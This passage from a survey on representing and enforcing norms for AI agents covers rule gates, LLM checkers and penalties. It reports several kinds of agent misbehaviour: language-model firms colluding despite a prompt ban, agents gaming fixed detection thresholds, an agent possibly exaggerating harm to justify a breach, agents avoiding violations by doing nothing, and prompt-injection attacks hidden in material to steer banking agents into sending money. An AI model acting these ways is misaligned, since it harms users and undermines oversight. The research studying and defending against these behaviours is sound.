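*Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith) bases the choice on who watches for violations. Institutions monitor legal norms and respond with fines or administrative measures, so these norms need a formal encoding. Peers monitor social norms and respond with stigma or a loss of reputation, so these norms don't need one. People monitor their own compliance with moral norms. On the cluster, a program that reads the job logs could check the 10-hour limit, but the 15-hour norm depends on members seeing one another's jobs. If the operator hid the logs from members for privacy, the program could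 still check the limit, but members might stop following the social norm.

### From purpose to representation

The cluster's operator could reasonably use several of these representations for different tasks. The mean of 14 hours is the right figure for estimating next month's electricity bill, and the wrong one for deciding whether an agent has broken the rules. Five common purposes call for different choices:

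| Purpose | Representation | What to store | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting people | Descriptive norm | How often people take each action in each situation | Records of behaviour, including rare situations | Predictions fail when people's beliefs change |
| Coordinating one's own agents | Equilibrium or social law | Payoffs and the chosen rule | The agents' goals and their effects on one another | Agents pick different equilibria, or an outsider exploits the rule |
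| Joining an unfamiliar community | Permissibility classifier | Candidate rules and how likely each one is | Violations and the reactions to them | The agent copies habits that nobody enforces |
| Obeying the law | Conditional obligations with exceptions | Rules, definitions, authorities and dates | The legal text and the facts it refers to | A missing definition, or an error in translating the text |
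| Simulating how norms change | Conditional preferences | Each agent's expectations, thresholds and weights | Repeated surveys of conduct, attitudes and beliefs about others | The outcome depends on thresholds that nobody has measured |

A frequency is enough for prediction only while conditions stay the same. After the operator published the survey of members' attitudes, a forecast based on past jobs would still be 14 hours. To predict the change, the operator would have needed to know that members had been relying on a mistaken belief, the kind of information in the last row of the table.

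A social law is enough while the operator controls all the agents. Once outsiders can submit jobs, the 10-hour limit needs a penalty, because an outsider's agent would gain by taking 16 hours.

A newcomer has the least data about a community's norms. *Reading the Room* points out that online communities often enforce their norms by removing or ignoring a message without explaining why. Cameras may not help much. When Chowdhury and colleagues turned their written stories about norms into comic strips, the five models' average accuracy fell from 95.3 to 83.6 per cent. The models had the most trouble with stories in which somebody punished bystanders for failing to punish an offender, with a median accuracy of 75 per cent. A model with this weakness might see that a colleague was being told off but misunderstand why.

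For simulations of changing norms, Morris-Martin and colleagues note that designers who fix the norms in advance have to redesign the agents whenever conditions change. They propose watching for behaviour that becomes common among the agents and then encoding it as an explicit norm. This would make a system more adaptable, but on the cluster it would turn a widespread violation into a 14-hour rule. Morris-Martin and colleagues themselves mention Mafia-controlled areas where extortion is the norm. Somebody therefore has to check a common practice before encoding it as a rule.

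### A fixed rule over a learned model

Many agents have to serve more than one of these purposes. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, has to follow written policy and also behave in ways that customers find acceptable. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a trade-off between the explicit norms of older systems and the more implicit norms of language-model agents. A designer of an older system could prove that gridlock would never occur if the agents followed its norms. Language-model agents express their norms in ordinary language and apply them according to context.

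A layered design uses both. If $L(s)$ is the set of actions that the written rules allow in situation $s$, $u$ is the value of an action to the agent, $C$ is a learned permissibility classifier and $\lambda$ is a penalty, the agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in L(s)} \bigl[\,u(s,a) - \lambda\,(1 - C(s,a))\,\bigr].$$

On the cluster, $L(s)$ contains only jobs of up to 10 hours, so the agent chooses a 10-hour job. The classifier has learned that 20-hour jobs draw complaints, but $L(s)$ already excludes them. The classifier makes a difference in cases the written rules don't cover, such as when an agent could fill the whole queue on the evening before everyone else's deadline.

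Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a fixed layer of this kind for agents based on language models. A model first reads a written policy and proposes rules. Ordinary software then checks the rules and turns them into a gate, which allows or blocks each action before it happens. The gate uses only what the customer has said and what the company's systems have returned. It ignores the agent's own claims, such as a claim that it has verified a customer's identity.

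They tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which language models handle simulated customer-service requests. Without the gate, 66.3 per cent of the agent's changes to airline bookings and related records broke the policy, compared with 2.6 per cent with it. In the retail version, the figure fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. The airline agent also became more likely to succeed at the same task several times in a row.

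The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy's requirement for the customer's explicit confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the agent without a gate broke the policy 36.8 per cent of the time instead of 66.3. The gate still helps a great deal under that reading.

The model often made mistakes when translating text into rules. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look anything up. A person might notice that such rules make no sense, but a gate applies them exactly as written. Only 10 of the 79 proposed rules for the airline passed the checks, and only 5 of the 53 for the shop. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

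A correct rule can also block legitimate work. In a banking test, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, to make it send them money. These attacks succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time without the gate and never with it. One of the gate's rules allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before, so it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. When there was no attack, the agent completed 79.2 per cent of tasks without the gate and 70.8 per cent with it, although with only 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

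The alternative is to use a second language model to check each action. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model processes the whole conversation and the policy, then sends the agent the steps it still has to take. This raised the share of airline tasks that agents completed on all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the agent. A model with access to the conversation can recognise that "go ahead, then" is consent, which is hard to capture in a fixed rule. But when Yu and colleagues rebuilt the method for comparison, the simulations took 74 per cent longer on average, while their own gate took microseconds per decision.

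*PolicyGuide* (2026) lies between the two. It turns the policy into a fixed workflow and uses a language model to track which steps the agent has completed. It had the best overall record of repeated success across three kinds of customer service. People checked the workflow by hand against the policy, but the language model may still be wrong when it judges a step complete.

### Penalties instead of a gate

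A gate needs to detect a violation before it happens, but some violations, such as an agreement between companies not to compete, only become visible over time. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one good.

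The experiment had three conditions, each simulated 90 times. The first had no rule. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public market data for signs of collusion, issued warnings, and then imposed fines and temporary suspensions. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the simulations without a rule, 44.4 per cent with the written prohibition and 5.6 per cent with enforcement.

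The prohibition alone made no reliable difference. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher with the prohibition than without any rule, at 3.60 compared with 2.93 on a scale from 0 to 4. These models had the rule in their prompts and could presumably have explained it. Storing a norm in a prompt therefore does not ensure that it affects what an agent does, particularly when the agent gains by breaking it.

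Enforcement did not prevent all violations either. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 simulations involved at least one warning, fine or suspension. The design relies on deterrence and does not assume that the firms care about the rule.

Two features of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. Firms in the third condition also received a notice every round about their status and how to recover from a penalty, so this information may have contributed to the result along with the fines. The program also looked for market concentration and firm specialisation, which the researchers used to score collusion. Firms could have learned to stay just below the program's thresholds, as the agent on the cluster stops just under 20 hours. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming.

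### When the layers disagree

If every layer only sets an upper limit, staying within the lowest one, which is 10 hours on the cluster, satisfies them all. Real conflicts arise when one norm requires what another forbids, or when two rules imply different conclusions about the same case.

The Dagstuhl chapter recommends that software handle such conflicts using three traditional legal principles: a more specific rule overrides a general one, a rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes how a language model can find the relevant facts, such as the dates of two laws, and a conventional program can then apply the principle. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but somebody has to encode the rules and all their exceptions, which is an enormous job in a complex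 area of law.

The principles can also contradict one another. Suppose the cluster's operator made a rule in 2024 that the genetics group may run jobs for 24 hours, then announced in 2026 that no job may exceed 10. The geneticists get 24 hours if the more specific rule prevails, but 10 if the later one does. The agent needs a further rule about which principle comes first, or somebody to ask. The Dagstuhl chapter suggests comparing the values that the rules promote, but somebody still has to rank those values.

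An exception works only if the agent can tell that it applies. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the agent has to infer this from its stored knowledge. If urgent medical jobs may run past 10 hours but nobody has labelled a particular job as medical, the agent will stop it at 10 hours and delay the patient's result, even though the rule is correct.

Some conflicts depend on timing. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a robot that assists a person at home. One rule requires it to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another bars it from calling for three minutes if the person has fallen and does not agree to a call. If the person refuses at noon and the alarm sounds 30 seconds later, the robot must call by 12:02:30 but may not call until 12:03. Formal analysis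 can find this conflict before anyone uses the robot. One proposed repair is to shorten the ban to one minute.

The repair makes the rules consistent, but it may not be the best one. Someone who refuses help after a fall has not refused help with a fire, so it would make more sense for the alarm to cancel the ban at once. A consistency check can show that two rules conflict without showing which one people would want to change.

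A designer can also rank whole types of norm in advance. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for long-running agents, has a hierarchy of 14 levels, with ethical norms at the top, followed by legal, professional and safety norms, and aesthetic norms at the bottom. The system uses eight fixed rules to reach a verdict on a conflict and records each rule it applies, so people can check how it reached a decision. They may still disagree with the ranking, which puts professional norms above safety norms.

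A strict ranking doesn't account for how bad each violation is. Suppose that stopping a job at 10 hours would corrupt files that everyone uses, while another 20 minutes would let it finish safely. If the written limit always outranks the group's customs, the agent will corrupt the files. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe a method that compares the severity of violations, so that an agent may commit a minor one now to avoid a serious one later. This method would let the job finish, but it would also give the agent a reason to exaggerate the harm of stopping, so someone other than that agent should set the severity scores.

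An agent can usually also satisfy every layer by doing nothing. If it can foresee the damage to the files, it could refuse to start the job, and would then break neither the limit nor the custom. A designer who measured only violations would regard this as a perfect result. In the airline test of NOMOS, the agent made 353 changes before Yu and colleagues added the gate and 116 after. It also completed its tasks more reliably with the gate, and the fall in violations would be much less impressive if it had not.
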